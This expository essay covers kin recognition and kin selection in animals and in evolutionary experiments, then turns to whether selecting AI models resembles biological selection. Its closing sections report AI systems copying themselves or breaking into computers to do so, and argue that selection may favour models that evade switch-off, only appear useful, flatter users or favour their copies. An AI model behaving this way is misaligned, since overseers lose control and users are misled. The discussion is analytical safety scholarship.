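The accent is also an imperfect guide to kinship. In a sample of 181 helpers, 57% of the pairs that received help included a parent, offspring or full sibling of the helper, 13% included a more distant relative such as a half-sibling, and 30% were unrelated. *Helping decisions and kin recognition in long-tailed tits* (Leedale, Lachlan and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,116 recorded calls from 98 birds to find out why. Related birds sounded more alike, and the calls of 19 helpers were more like those of the males they helped than those of other males nesting within 750 metres. But the calls of relatives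 and non-relatives overlapped, and the unrelated breeders that received help sounded as similar to their helpers as relatives did. Helpers probably mistake these non-relatives for kin, since they gain nothing detectable from feeding unrelated chicks.

These errors lower helpers' average relatedness to the chicks only slightly. According to Morinay and colleagues, it is 0.20 for helpers that help kin, zero for those that help others, and 0.17 across all helpers.

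Calls are probably only part of the mechanism. Helpers bring food more often to broods they are more closely related to, but this rate does not depend on how similar the calls are. They may also use smell, or remember which birds they spent the winter with. In the choice experiment, failed breeders did not help relatives that had wintered in a different flock. Leedale and her colleagues conclude that the birds probably rely on having known each other before, combined with several cues, including calls.

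A comparison with Melton Wood, a second site 27 kilometres away, makes it even less likely that the birds respond to relatedness itself. Farmland surrounds the wood, so fewer young birds leave, and 10.6% of pairs of adults there were close relatives, compared with 7.0% in the Rivelin Valley. Yet failed breeders did not help more often in Melton Wood, where 17.5% became helpers, compared with 22.9% in the valley, a difference that was not statistically significant.

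A cue learned in the nest is useful only if nest-mates still live near one another as adults. Young long-tailed tits often disperse in groups, and over half of the immigrants to the Rivelin Valley arrived in groups that included siblings. Relatives also stay together on long migrations. Researchers in Estonia caught 27 flocks on their way south, and 82% of the birds were travelling with a parent, offspring or full sibling. The cue remains reliable because of how the birds live, so it could become useless if their way of life changed, even if they were as closely related as before.

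### Growing up together

Belding's ground squirrels, the callers in Sherman's study, also rely on who shared their nest. Holmes and Sherman (1982), in *The Ontogeny of Kin Recognition in Two Species of Ground Squirrels*, swapped newborn pups between the litters of captive females. Later they put the young squirrels together in pairs and recorded how often each pair fought. Squirrels raised in the same litter seldom fought, whether or not they were siblings.

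However, in the same experiment, sisters that had grown up in different litters fought less than unrelated females that had also grown up apart. Males showed no such difference. Kinship also had an effect in the wild. A female squirrel usually mates with more than one male, so a litter can contain both full sisters and half-sisters, who grow up in the same burrow and are equally familiar with each other. Full sisters fought less and helped each other more than half-sisters did.

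Biologists call the first mechanism prior association. An animal learns to recognise the individuals around it early in life and later treats them differently from strangers. In the second, phenotype matching, the animal forms a general template, perhaps of a smell, from its nest-mates or itself and compares newcomers with it, so it can favour relatives it has never met. Phenotype matching looks more like identification than prior association does, but the animal only compares smells, and it would also favour an unrelated stranger that happened to smell right.

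Leedale, Li and Hatchwell (2020), in *Kith or Kin?*, conclude that genetic cues to kinship are rare and that learned or environmental cues explain most kin recognition more simply. There are exceptions even among birds, such as peacocks, which prefer to display alongside relatives, including ones they have never met.

Humans are the obvious place to look for explicit identification of relatives. In *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) asked some 600 people how many favours they did for each sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling, and how disgusting they would find sex with him or her. The researchers compared the answers with how long the two had lived in the same home as children and whether the person had seen their own mother caring for the sibling as a newborn.

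The second cue, seeing one's mother care for the newborn, is very reliable, but only older siblings can have it, because younger ones were not yet born. As expected, for people who had seen their mother with the baby, the number of years they had lived together made no further difference. Among younger siblings, more years together went with more altruism and stronger sexual aversion. These are self-reports, and a correlation across families could have other causes, but it is hard to think of another explanation for why the years would matter only for younger siblings.

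Growing up together can act as a cue of kinship even when people know they are unrelated. On Israeli kibbutzim, children of the same age from different families used to live in small groups in children's houses rather than with their parents. In 1971 the sociologist Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people from kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of those couples had been together throughout their first six years. The members knew that they were not siblings, and nobody forbade them to marry.

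The statistics do not show how the members felt about one another. The groups were small, and young adults met many other people during military service, so one would expect few such marriages even without any aversion. In later interviews, many people from kibbutzim said they had been attracted to members of their group. There is stronger evidence of aversion from Taiwan, where some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who had grown up apart. The families pressed for these marriages, so lack of opportunity cannot explain the result.

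Sahlins also claimed, more broadly, that no human society arranges marriage, residence and descent as kin selection would predict. This is partly right, since people commonly organise themselves in ways that do not follow genetic relatedness, and many societies class some cousins with siblings and others with potential spouses. But a rule based on who grew up in the same house does not have to match the family tree, and where custom changes who grows up with whom, the feelings that depend on growing up together should change too.

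### When it pays to tell relatives apart

If nearly everyone an animal meets is a sibling, it can help whoever is there. If hardly anyone is, it does best to help nobody, unless it can pick out the rare sibling. Recognition is most valuable between these extremes, and one can calculate its value from the benefit and cost used earlier (b = 3 and c = 1).

Suppose some of the animals it meets are full siblings, with a relatedness of 1/2, and the rest are unrelated. Helping a sibling again adds 0.5 to the helper's inclusive fitness, and helping a stranger lowers it by 1. The last column of the table compares an animal that always recognises its siblings with one that cannot recognise them and helps either everyone or no one, whichever is better.

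| Share of siblings | Average effect of helping everyone | Average effect of helping only siblings | Gain from telling them apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 in 10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 in 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 in 5 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 10 | −0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gain from telling siblings apart from strangers is largest where the two are mixed and helping everyone just breaks even. It can also grow with the value of the help. If two in five are siblings, raising b from 3 to 6 raises the gain from 0.2 to 0.6. These figures assume that recognition takes no effort and never fails, and they leave out competition between relatives, so real animals gain less.

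Griffin and West (2003), in *Kin Discrimination and the Benefit of Helping in Cooperatively Breeding Vertebrates*, compared species of birds and mammals in which non-breeding helpers assist a dominant pair. They found that helpers favour kin more strongly in species where their help does more for the young. Other comparative work, which Leedale and colleagues cite, finds stronger discrimination where the average relatedness within groups is lower and more variable. Both results are correlations between species that also differ in many other ways, but they help explain why many helpers do not discriminate. In most cooperative birds, young that have not yet left home help their parents raise the next brood. They have little choice of whom to help, and nearly all the candidates are kin.

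Parents face the same problem with their own chicks. *Individual vocal recognition across taxa*, a review of playback experiments, reports that bank swallow parents responded more to the calls of their own chicks than to those of strangers, while barn swallow and tree swallow parents did not. Bank swallows dig their nests close together in sandy banks, and the young of different families mix once they can fly. A barn swallow or tree swallow can usually assume that the chicks in its nest are its own.

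Males have a further reason to discriminate between chicks, because their mates sometimes have chicks by other males. House sparrows should be a good species in which to look for this, since such chicks are fairly common and males are known to adjust their care to social cues. *No evidence for kin recognition in a passerine bird* (2019) tested for it in a large, long-term dataset that included genetic relatedness, and found no sign that males favoured their own chicks. According to the same paper, barn swallow fathers do not underfeed unrelated chicks, although zebra finches appear to treat related and unrelated young differently. A failure to find discrimination does not show that birds cannot recognise their young, because they may notice a difference and still feed every chick to avoid neglecting one of their own by mistake.

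In some species the cue has disappeared altogether. Banded mongooses live in groups in which several females give birth on the same night in a shared den, and no adult can tell whose pups are whose. In *A Veil of Ignorance Can Promote Fairness in a Mammal Society* (2021), Marshall and colleagues gave extra food to half of the pregnant females in each of several groups in Uganda. The pups in the communal litters then differed more in birth weight, as expected if better-fed mothers have bigger pups. After the birth, the mothers given extra food cared more for the other mothers' pups than for their own. The smaller pups caught up, and both sets of pups survived equally well.

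The fed mothers could not have been aiming at other females' young, because they did not know which these were. They presumably responded to something visible, such as a pup's size. The paper's title refers to an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people would choose fair rules if they did not know their own place in society. A mother who cannot tell which pup is hers benefits from helping the weakest, since it might be her own and food makes the most difference to it. This need not involve kin selection in the narrow sense, but it shows how precisely care can reach a particular set of recipients without anyone identifying them.

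### A gene that picks out its own carriers

Red fire ants have a cue that depends on a single stretch of the genome rather than on family life. Some of their colonies have many egg-laying queens, which are hardly related to one another. Keller and Ross (1998), in *Selfish Genes: A Green Beard in the Red Fire Ant*, studied a gene called Gp-9, which has two versions, B and b. In these colonies, workers kill queens with two copies of B when they start to lay eggs, but queens with one copy of each version survive. Most of the killers carry b themselves, and they appear to recognise their victims by an odour that can rub off on other ants.

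The b version thus causes its carriers to kill queens that lack it, which makes it a green beard that works through harm instead of help. It doesn't take over completely, because females with two copies of b die early for other reasons. Geneticists later found that Gp-9 lies in a block of several hundred genes that ants inherit together, which may explain why the odour and the killing have stayed together.

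Workers that carry b can kill a queen with two copies of B even if she is their mother or sister. So an animal may discriminate very accurately without favouring its family.

### What mistakes reveal

Reed warblers go on feeding a cuckoo chick in their nest even after it grows larger than they are. This makes sense if, instead of recognising their own young, they follow something like Dawkins's rule of feeding whatever squawks in the nest, which works well when there is no cuckoo. Selection keeps such a rule because, on average, it has helped relatives in the past. The animal follows the cue even when the recipient is not kin, and a language model that responds to the words "your copy" might do the same when the label is false.

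Leedale and her colleagues distinguish acceptance errors, in which an animal treats a stranger as kin, from rejection errors, in which it treats kin as a stranger. A stricter rule leads to fewer acceptance errors but more rejection errors, because relatives vary and strangers sometimes resemble them. Which error matters more depends on how often strangers turn up and how much harm each error does.

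The risk of abandoning their own chicks by mistake helps to explain why hosts put up with cuckoo chicks. A newly hatched common cuckoo pushes the hosts' eggs out of the nest, so abandoning it cannot save their brood and only gives them time to breed again. Suppose that three nests in a hundred contain a cuckoo, and that a pair that starts again raises on average half a normal brood. Parents then gain half a brood by abandoning a cuckoo and lose half a brood by abandoning their own chicks. Even if parents recognised every cuckoo, a rule of abandoning suspect chicks would do more harm than good if more than three pairs in a hundred abandoned their own young.

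Eggs are different, because a warbler that throws out a cuckoo's egg in time saves its whole brood. Some hosts reject eggs that look wrong, and the common cuckoo has evolved separate races whose eggs tend to match those of their usual hosts. As hosts have become stricter about which eggs they accept, cuckoos have evolved closer matches. Cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, exploit the cue that governs feeding. Their chicks exaggerate the host chicks' begging display and get more food.

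Cuckoo chicks also follow rules that can go wrong. A chick of the race raised by reed warblers falls quiet when it hears a reed warbler's alarm call, which makes the chick harder for a predator to find. When researchers moved some of these chicks into the nests of robins and dunnocks, whose alarm calls sound different, the chicks ignored their new hosts' alarms but still responded to those of reed warblers.

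## Selection experiments with microbes, hens, robots and simulated agents

Limited dispersal raises both relatedness and competition among neighbors, so field biologists can rarely separate their effects. In laboratory experiments and simulations, researchers can independently set relatedness, the scale of competition and how much helping reduces the helper's fitness, then measure how common helping becomes over generations.

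### Bacteria that share iron

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a bacterium that infects people, including those with cystic fibrosis. It needs iron, which is scarce inside the human body, so it releases molecules called siderophores that bind iron and make it usable. Any cell nearby can take up this iron, including cells that made no siderophores. Where iron is plentiful, mutants that make no siderophores outgrow the producers because they don't use resources making them. Where iron is scarce, the mutants grow much better if producers are present.

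Researchers in Edinburgh and Bath used such a mutant as the cheat and an ordinary strain as the producer. The siderophore is green, so they could count the two strains by the colour of their colonies. They started 16 populations, each divided among 12 tubes, with equal numbers of producers and cheats. The bacteria grew for 24 hours, about seven generations, and the researchers then picked colonies to start a new set of tubes. They ran six rounds in all, or about 42 generations.

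The experimenters made relatedness high by starting each tube with a single clone, so that producers shared siderophores only with producers, and low by starting each tube with two clones. They varied the scale of competition by changing how they picked the colonies for the next generation. In half of the populations they mixed the contents of all the tubes first, so a tube that had grown well supplied more of the colonies. In the other half every tube supplied the same number of colonies, so a productive tube had no advantage and a strain could gain only by outgrowing the other strain in its own tube.

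Producers did better when relatedness was high and when the tubes competed with one another. They became significantly more common in only one of the four treatments, the one that combined both conditions. Cheats spread in two of the others, and the proportions did not change significantly in the last. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local. Together, these effects explained 94% of the variation in how common producers were at the end.

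Relatedness loses its effect as competition becomes more local because what matters is relatedness measured against competitors, as in the formula with Q and Q̄. Suppose that tube-mates have a relatedness of 0.75 in one population and 0.25 in another. If all competition is between tubes, selection depends on these values. If half of it is within tubes, effective relatedness falls to 0.60 and 0.14, and if all of it is within tubes, both values are zero.

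The cells did not need to recognise anything, since they released the siderophores into the liquid around them. The researchers started with both strains, so the experiment shows which strain selection favours, not how the helpful one arises. The same bacteria in the same tubes evolved differently when the researchers stopped mixing the cultures, so the result also depends on the experimenter's procedure. Simulations of evolution depend on the procedure too. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, call the rule that assigns numbers of offspring a key but often neglected component of such models.

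### Hens chosen by the cage

Egg farmers often keep several hens in one cage, where some hens peck out the feathers of others or kill them. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can lower total production, because those hens also tend to do the most damage to their cage-mates.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorn hens. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole based on the cage's performance. For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line with one hen to a cage.

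In the second generation, 68% of the selected hens died within a year. By the sixth, only 8.8% did, about the same as the hens that lived alone (9.1%). Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens lived longer, though the rate at which living hens laid also rose by about a third. Most of the change in survival had occurred by the third generation, which was faster than Muir expected. He suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of such hens.

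The unselected hens lived alone, so they can't be used to check whether conditions in the shared cages improved over the years for some other reason. But *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes an earlier, more direct comparison of hens bred from the same base population. Selecting individual hens made survival worse, with more feather pecking and cannibalism, while selecting whole families improved it greatly. Better housing would not easily explain both results.

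The hens mainly became less harmful rather than more helpful, but selection by cage can favour both changes for the same reason. A breeder who looks only at a cage's total output ignores how much each hen lays. If a hen leaves food to her cage-mates and lays one egg fewer, but they lay three more between them, the whole cage is more likely to breed, including her. Selection therefore favours any behaviour that raises the total, even among unrelated hens.

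Relatedness still determines how much heritable variation selection can act on, since a breeder who chooses between cages can use only the differences between cages. In randomly composed cages of nine, a ninth of the heritable variation lies between cages, because each hen makes up a ninth of her cage. With half-sisters the proportion is 1/9 + (8/9 × 1/4), or one third. If each cage held nine copies of one hen, all the variation would lie between cages. Similarly, all the variation would lie between teams if a developer gave each version of a model its own team of copies and kept the version whose team did best.

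Experiments with randomly composed groups confirm that group selection can work even when the groups are not families. The biologist Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for large or small population size. After nine rounds, groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that selecting single beetles had no effect. Leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis* likewise responded to selection of groups but not of single plants.

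Choosing whole families increases inbreeding, because few families contribute to the next generation. Muir and his two colleagues tried an alternative with Japanese quail, which also fight and kill one another. They kept the birds 16 to a cage and chose individual breeders by their weight at 43 days, counting dead birds as weighing nothing. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other, no two did.

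The researchers scored the birds in both lines by the same statistical method, which estimates a bird's genetic merit from its own weight and the weights of its relatives. In the line with family cages, those relatives were also its cagemates. If a family fought, many of its members grew slowly or died, which lowered the whole family's scores. The method thus gave some weight to the group even though it had no separate term for it.

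The experiment ran for 17 overlapping batches, with about five batches to a generation. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per batch in the family cages and by 0.13 grams, indistinguishable from no change, in the mixed ones. In the later batches, 6.6% of the birds in family cages died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% in mixed cages. The difference in deaths is modest, but the researchers produced it only by changing which birds lived together, without selecting for peacefulness.

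### Robots and the threshold for sharing

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* simulated its robots on a computer, so the researchers could set the cost of a behaviour to any value, which breeders cannot do.

Groups of eight robots searched an arena half a metre square for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward, c, for itself or give it up, in which case the other seven robots split a reward of b. A neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot's wheels and determined whether it shared. The robot's genes were the weights of these connections, which started at random values, so the first robots moved aimlessly and shared about half of what they happened to deliver.

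Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers set relatedness by cloning robots before forming the groups. A group of eight different robots had a relatedness of 0, a group of eight clones had 1, and a group of one robot with seven clones of another had about 0.75. They tested five values of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations.

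When relatedness was greater than c/b, the robots ended up sharing most of their food, and when it was smaller they shared almost none. When c was a hundredth of b, sharing became common at every relatedness above zero. When relatedness equalled c/b, average sharing stayed near one half, but the populations' final levels varied more than ten times as much as in the other treatments, as one would expect if selection was neutral.

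The researchers did not program Hamilton's rule into the robots. A robot's score was the number of items it kept plus its portion of the items others shared, with no bonus for the success of its clones. The robots could not identify their clones, since they all looked the same, started in random places and could not remember past encounters. In a group of seven clones and one other robot, the other robot received as much help per item as the clones did. Sharing evolved from the researchers' choices about which robots lived together and which competed.

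*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a simpler case, with populations of 100 robots that met in pairs. In half of the simulations each robot was paired with a clone, and in the other half with a random partner. After 500 generations, helping was common in all the populations paired with clones and very rare in the others. Unrelated robots that could see their partners helped less often than robots that could not see them and helped only by accident, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

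### Digital organisms that choose whom to help

The robots could not direct their help to particular recipients. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) let several ways of directing help compete. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for space. Each trial began with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions on a grid. An offspring took over one of its parents' cells or an adjacent cell, replacing any program already there. Energy let a program run faster and so reproduce sooner.

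The researchers added instructions for giving energy away, which mutations could insert into a program. Each gift took 5 units from the giver and gave the recipient 50. They ran 50 trials of each experiment and counted how often programs at the end used each instruction, up to 100 gifts per program.

In the first experiment, programs could give to a parent or offspring in a neighbouring cell, or to a random neighbour. Giving to kin rose almost to the limit. Random giving became rarer than an instruction that did nothing, which shows that selection acted against it, even though neighbours in Avida are often related. Taylor's result probably explains why.

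The next instruction gave energy to any neighbour whose program differed from the giver's by fewer than 15 changes. Similarity indicated shared genes better than parentage did, because about a third of the gifts to kin had gone to programs that differed by more than that. Programs gave about 90 times on the basis of similarity and fewer than 10 times on the basis of kinship.

Clune and colleagues then added a green beard, an instruction that made a program give only to neighbours that carried the same instruction and had used it at least once. They expected it to win, but programs continued to give by similarity. A program that gave once qualified for as much help as one that gave a hundred times, so selection could not raise the amount of giving. The green beard did win when a program had to give the maximum of 100 times to qualify. It also won when there were many beard colours and any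 mutation that changed how much a program gave also changed its colour, so the colour showed how much the program gave.

The experiment therefore supports the prediction that selection favours more accurate targeting, provided that accuracy covers how much the recipient helps as well as whether it helps. It does not show how organisms could acquire such accuracy, because the Avida software identified parents or counted the instructions two programs shared, without error.

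### Agents that learn during their lifetime

Unlike the robots and digital organisms, AI agents learn, so a researcher can let evolution shape what an agent finds rewarding and let the agent learn how to behave from those rewards. In an early example, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), agents played two games in groups of five. In one, the players collected apples from a field, but apples grew only if someone left to clean up a water supply, which earned nothing. In the other, apples grew back only where the players had left enough of them unpicked.

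Each agent had a policy network, which chose its moves and improved by reinforcement learning. It also had a very small reward network, which could add to or subtract from the agent's reward when other players succeeded. A program copied the settings of successful agents to others, with small random changes, so the reward networks evolved while the policy networks learned. The population had 50 agents, and 500 games of 1,000 steps ran in parallel.

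If the program had matched agents at random and scored each by its own apples, theory would predict no altruism. The researchers therefore tried matching agents by how cooperative they had recently been, for instance by how many steps they had spent cleaning. They compared this to a green beard. Agents could not fake this signal because the program that ran the games counted the steps, and the researchers acknowledged that such signals are not normally available.

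In their other scheme, the program gave all five players in a game the same reward network and evaluated this network by the group's total score. It still evaluated each policy network by its own player's score. Like a family of Muir's hens, the shared reward network did well only if the whole group did. Wang and colleagues reported that this scheme solved both dilemmas without a hand-written preference for cooperation. The researchers designed the grouping and the scoring, but the content of the reward network and the players' behaviour came from evolution and learning.

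Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, build much more into the design. Their agents play a game in which each player can give up c to provide b to the other. Every agent has a string of artificial genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus h times the other player's payoff, where h is the proportion of genes they share. Helping therefore raises an agent's reward if hb exceeds c, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r.

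In the main experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants each, learned separately how to treat each opponent. They could tell opponents apart but not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents above the threshold but not with those below it, and without the added term they never cooperated. The agreement with Hamilton's rule is weak evidence of what selection or ordinary training would produce, because the researchers had built the rule into the reward. The experiment did show that simple learners could work out from their rewards whom to help, without any information about genes.

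A population under natural selection would not necessarily evolve to help the same opponents. Any two of the 64 strings share half their genes on average, but relatedness counts only similarity above that average. With b = 3 and c = 1, agents with this reward should help opponents with 42 of the 64 strings, including their own, but only 7 of the strings have a relatedness above one third.

In a second experiment the agents could not tell opponents apart, and most of an agent's links were to others with identical genes. They cooperated more when they had fewer links to outsiders, as theories of limited dispersal predict, although some cooperation appeared even without the added reward. These agents did not reproduce, so their relatives could not compete for places, and the cancellation that Taylor found could not arise. Rosseau and colleagues plan to use a virtual world with births, mutations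 and limited food. They expect agents there to favour close relatives over distant ones when food runs short.

*Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Hamilton's rule as a formula for deciding when one agent should help another, with no role for inheritance. It replaces fitness with productivity, such as the rate at which an agent completes tasks, and derives relatedness from the agents' tasks and goals. Two agents could therefore count as close relatives without sharing any code.

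### Language models that reproduce

None of the agents described so far was a language model. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asks whether a language model can reproduce and evolve. Other researchers had already shown that an AI agent can copy its own weights file to start a new instance. Hintze points out that such copies are exact, so selection has no variation to act on unless the model reproduces imperfectly.

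In the simplest of Hintze's experiments, the genome is a program of 1,791 characters. When the program runs, it creates a small neural network and trains it on the program's own text until the network has memorised it. A sandbox then prompts the network with "Let there be life!" and records the program it writes, which is the genome of the next generation. The network picks each character with some randomness, and its occasional errors are the mutations.

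Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and took 20 offspring from each parent. Between 14 and 15 of every 20 were exact copies, and all the mutations were fatal, since almost any error breaks a program. When Hintze added a long passage of comments, which the computer ignores, one offspring survived with a misspelled word there. This variation was heritable, since all 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of these.

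| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It copies its weights file | Every weight | None | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| It writes out a program that trains the offspring | The program | Errors in writing | Reproduces, and selection improves it |
| Its weights produce the code that mutates and copies them | The weights | Mutations made by that code | Breaks down, stops changing, or adapts a little and stalls |
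| It teaches the offspring with text that it generates | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing | Passes on the program almost exactly but only part of the knowledge |

Most of these networks had only 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. To test teaching, Hintze used a pre-trained model, though one of the smallest, and concluded that large models cannot yet reproduce this way at an acceptable cost. Hintze did not test copying a model and fine-tuning the copy, which is the closest of these methods to what developers do.

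Selection in these experiments improved the networks, while parts of the genome that it did not affect drifted. It also favoured lower mutation rates, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. An organism always makes some errors when it copies its genes, but a language model can be copied without any. A lineage copied this way would stop adapting, so it could neither gain nor lose a tendency to help relatives. Selection could still change the proportions of several such lineages, as it did with the two strains of bacteria, until one displaced the others.

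None of Hintze's experiments tests whether models begin to help their relatives. For safety, the sandbox prevented each model from reading or changing any other model's files, so the models could not help one another. An adapted experiment could let models give away something they need, such as training time, and vary whether the recipients come from the giver's lineage.

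## Whether building and choosing AI models is selection in the biological sense

Hintze's networks evolved because an experimenter set them up to do so. Commercial AI models multiply through the choices of developers, who train them, compare checkpoints and release one, and of customers, who adopt it or go elsewhere. Kin selection can act on these models only if this process is the kind of selection Hamilton's rule describes, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

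### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that building and choosing AI models is selection in the biological sense comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's test, under which natural selection acts on a population if its members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds propagate faster than others. None of these conditions refers to genes, and Hendrycks argues that they don't require reproduction either, only some resemblance from one round to the next.

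AI models seem to meet all three conditions. Models vary because companies adapt them to different purposes. New models resemble old ones because developers copy weights, reuse training data and imitate rivals. Customers adopt some models more widely than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft's later browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

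Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour undesirable traits along with useful ones. A model that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. A model that a company has come to depend on will probably last longer than one it can easily switch off, even if the first causes problems. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", and will tend to win business from it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will act in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. This definition includes nepotism, so a model that gave up its own resources for its copies could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense and altruistic in the biologists' sense.

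Kin selection makes animals help one another, but Hendrycks thinks that among AIs it would make matters worse for people. Preserving humans would not help AIs spread their own information, because humans and AIs are too different. AIs "will have far more kinship with one another than with us", so kin selection would make them favour one another.

Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round here, writing that kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, when it has to be smaller. The error doesn't affect the conclusion about people, because the correct rule doesn't favour costly help to non-relatives either. The claim that AIs would favour one another is weaker, because relatedness is measured against competitors. If two companies' models compete for the same customers, the features that all AI models share don't make those models kin. Kin selection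 would then lead a model to favour its own lineage over the rival company's models as well as over people.

Hendrycks might answer that AIs also compete with human workers, and that any two AIs are relatives in this wider contest, like the island lizards after they meet the mainland ones. But the AIs would still compete with each other. A model that accepted help from all AIs but helped only its own lineage would do better than one that helped them all, just as silent monkeys do better than callers within a troop.

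A comment on the forum post *AI and Evolution* suggests a solution to this problem. AIs may be able to examine each other's source code, recognise the helpful ones and exclude the rest, which would make selection between groups stronger than it is in biology. The code would serve as a green beard that is hard to fake. However, a neural network's source code reveals very little about its dispositions. These are in its weights, which neither people nor models can yet read reliably.

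Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks reached extreme conclusions without an explicit model, although evolutionary biology has many such models. The objection matters especially for kin selection, where someone arguing only in words can easily miss an effect like Taylor's cancellation. Other researchers have since modelled competing AI lineages mathematically.

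### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI models meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this, because the conditions are minimal and a process can meet them to different degrees. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features instead of luck. Bacteria evolving resistance to a drug are close to the textbook case. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply without varying.

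Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how much intelligent agents direct the process. Dogs evolved by selection, but breeders decided which dogs had puppies, and they put down or declined to breed dogs that attacked people. The resulting dogs are docile, even though a gene for docility can be described as a "selfish" replicator because it spread at the expense of other genes. Developers, customers and regulators likewise prefer obedient and helpful AI models, so fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish ones. The danger that Hendrycks describes would become real if AIs went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

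By this standard, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes house cats as only partly domesticated, because most roam and choose their own mates.

The argument is a good reply to the claim that selection must make AIs domineering, but a weaker reply to the claim that selection could make them favour their copies, because kin selection can also work when people choose which animals breed. Muir had full control over his hens' breeding and never scored a hen on how she treated her cage-mates, yet selecting whole families made the hens less violent. A developer who kept whichever version performed best in teams of its own copies could produce a similar change without intending or noticing it.

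### The 2026 exchange

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. An early example of an ecosystem scenario was Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved in it, followed by parasites of those parasites.

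Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they consider current methods to be "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. The agents also become better at modifying agents. Boudry objects that people still chose the tests, two sets of coding problems, and that success on these tests largely determines which agents have offspring.

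Müller and his colleagues also argue that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and hobbyists, companies and criminals all want different things from it. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a common plan, and this was still not blind selection. Having many breeders should even make it less likely that all AIs converge on one selfish type. This is a fair point about traits that breeders care about, but few users will have a preference about how a model treats its copies, so that trait would be a side effect of the traits they chose.

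The sharpest disagreement is about whether selecting for intelligence makes AIs harder to control. According to Müller and his colleagues, farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may. Boudry answers that chess computers now play far better than the best humans without having become harder to control. This comparison is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to run code and start other processes.

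Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller and colleagues responded in the same journal with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They wrote that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can evaluate a complex AI only by its behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to copy themselves. They granted that these abilities had not evolved, but thought the abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

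Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders, too, judged animals by what they could see. His deeper objection is that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because deception does not affect how many copies of it there will be. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems struggling to survive.

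This is right about a single conversation, since no instance gains descendants by misleading a user. But such a feedback loop can exist among versions of a model, because a developer may keep the version that users rate highest, and that version may be the one that flatters them. Drexler's observation is also less of an obstacle to kin selection than Boudry suggests, because a model's parameters could act as genes, with instances as short-lived carriers that leave no offspring, like worker bees.

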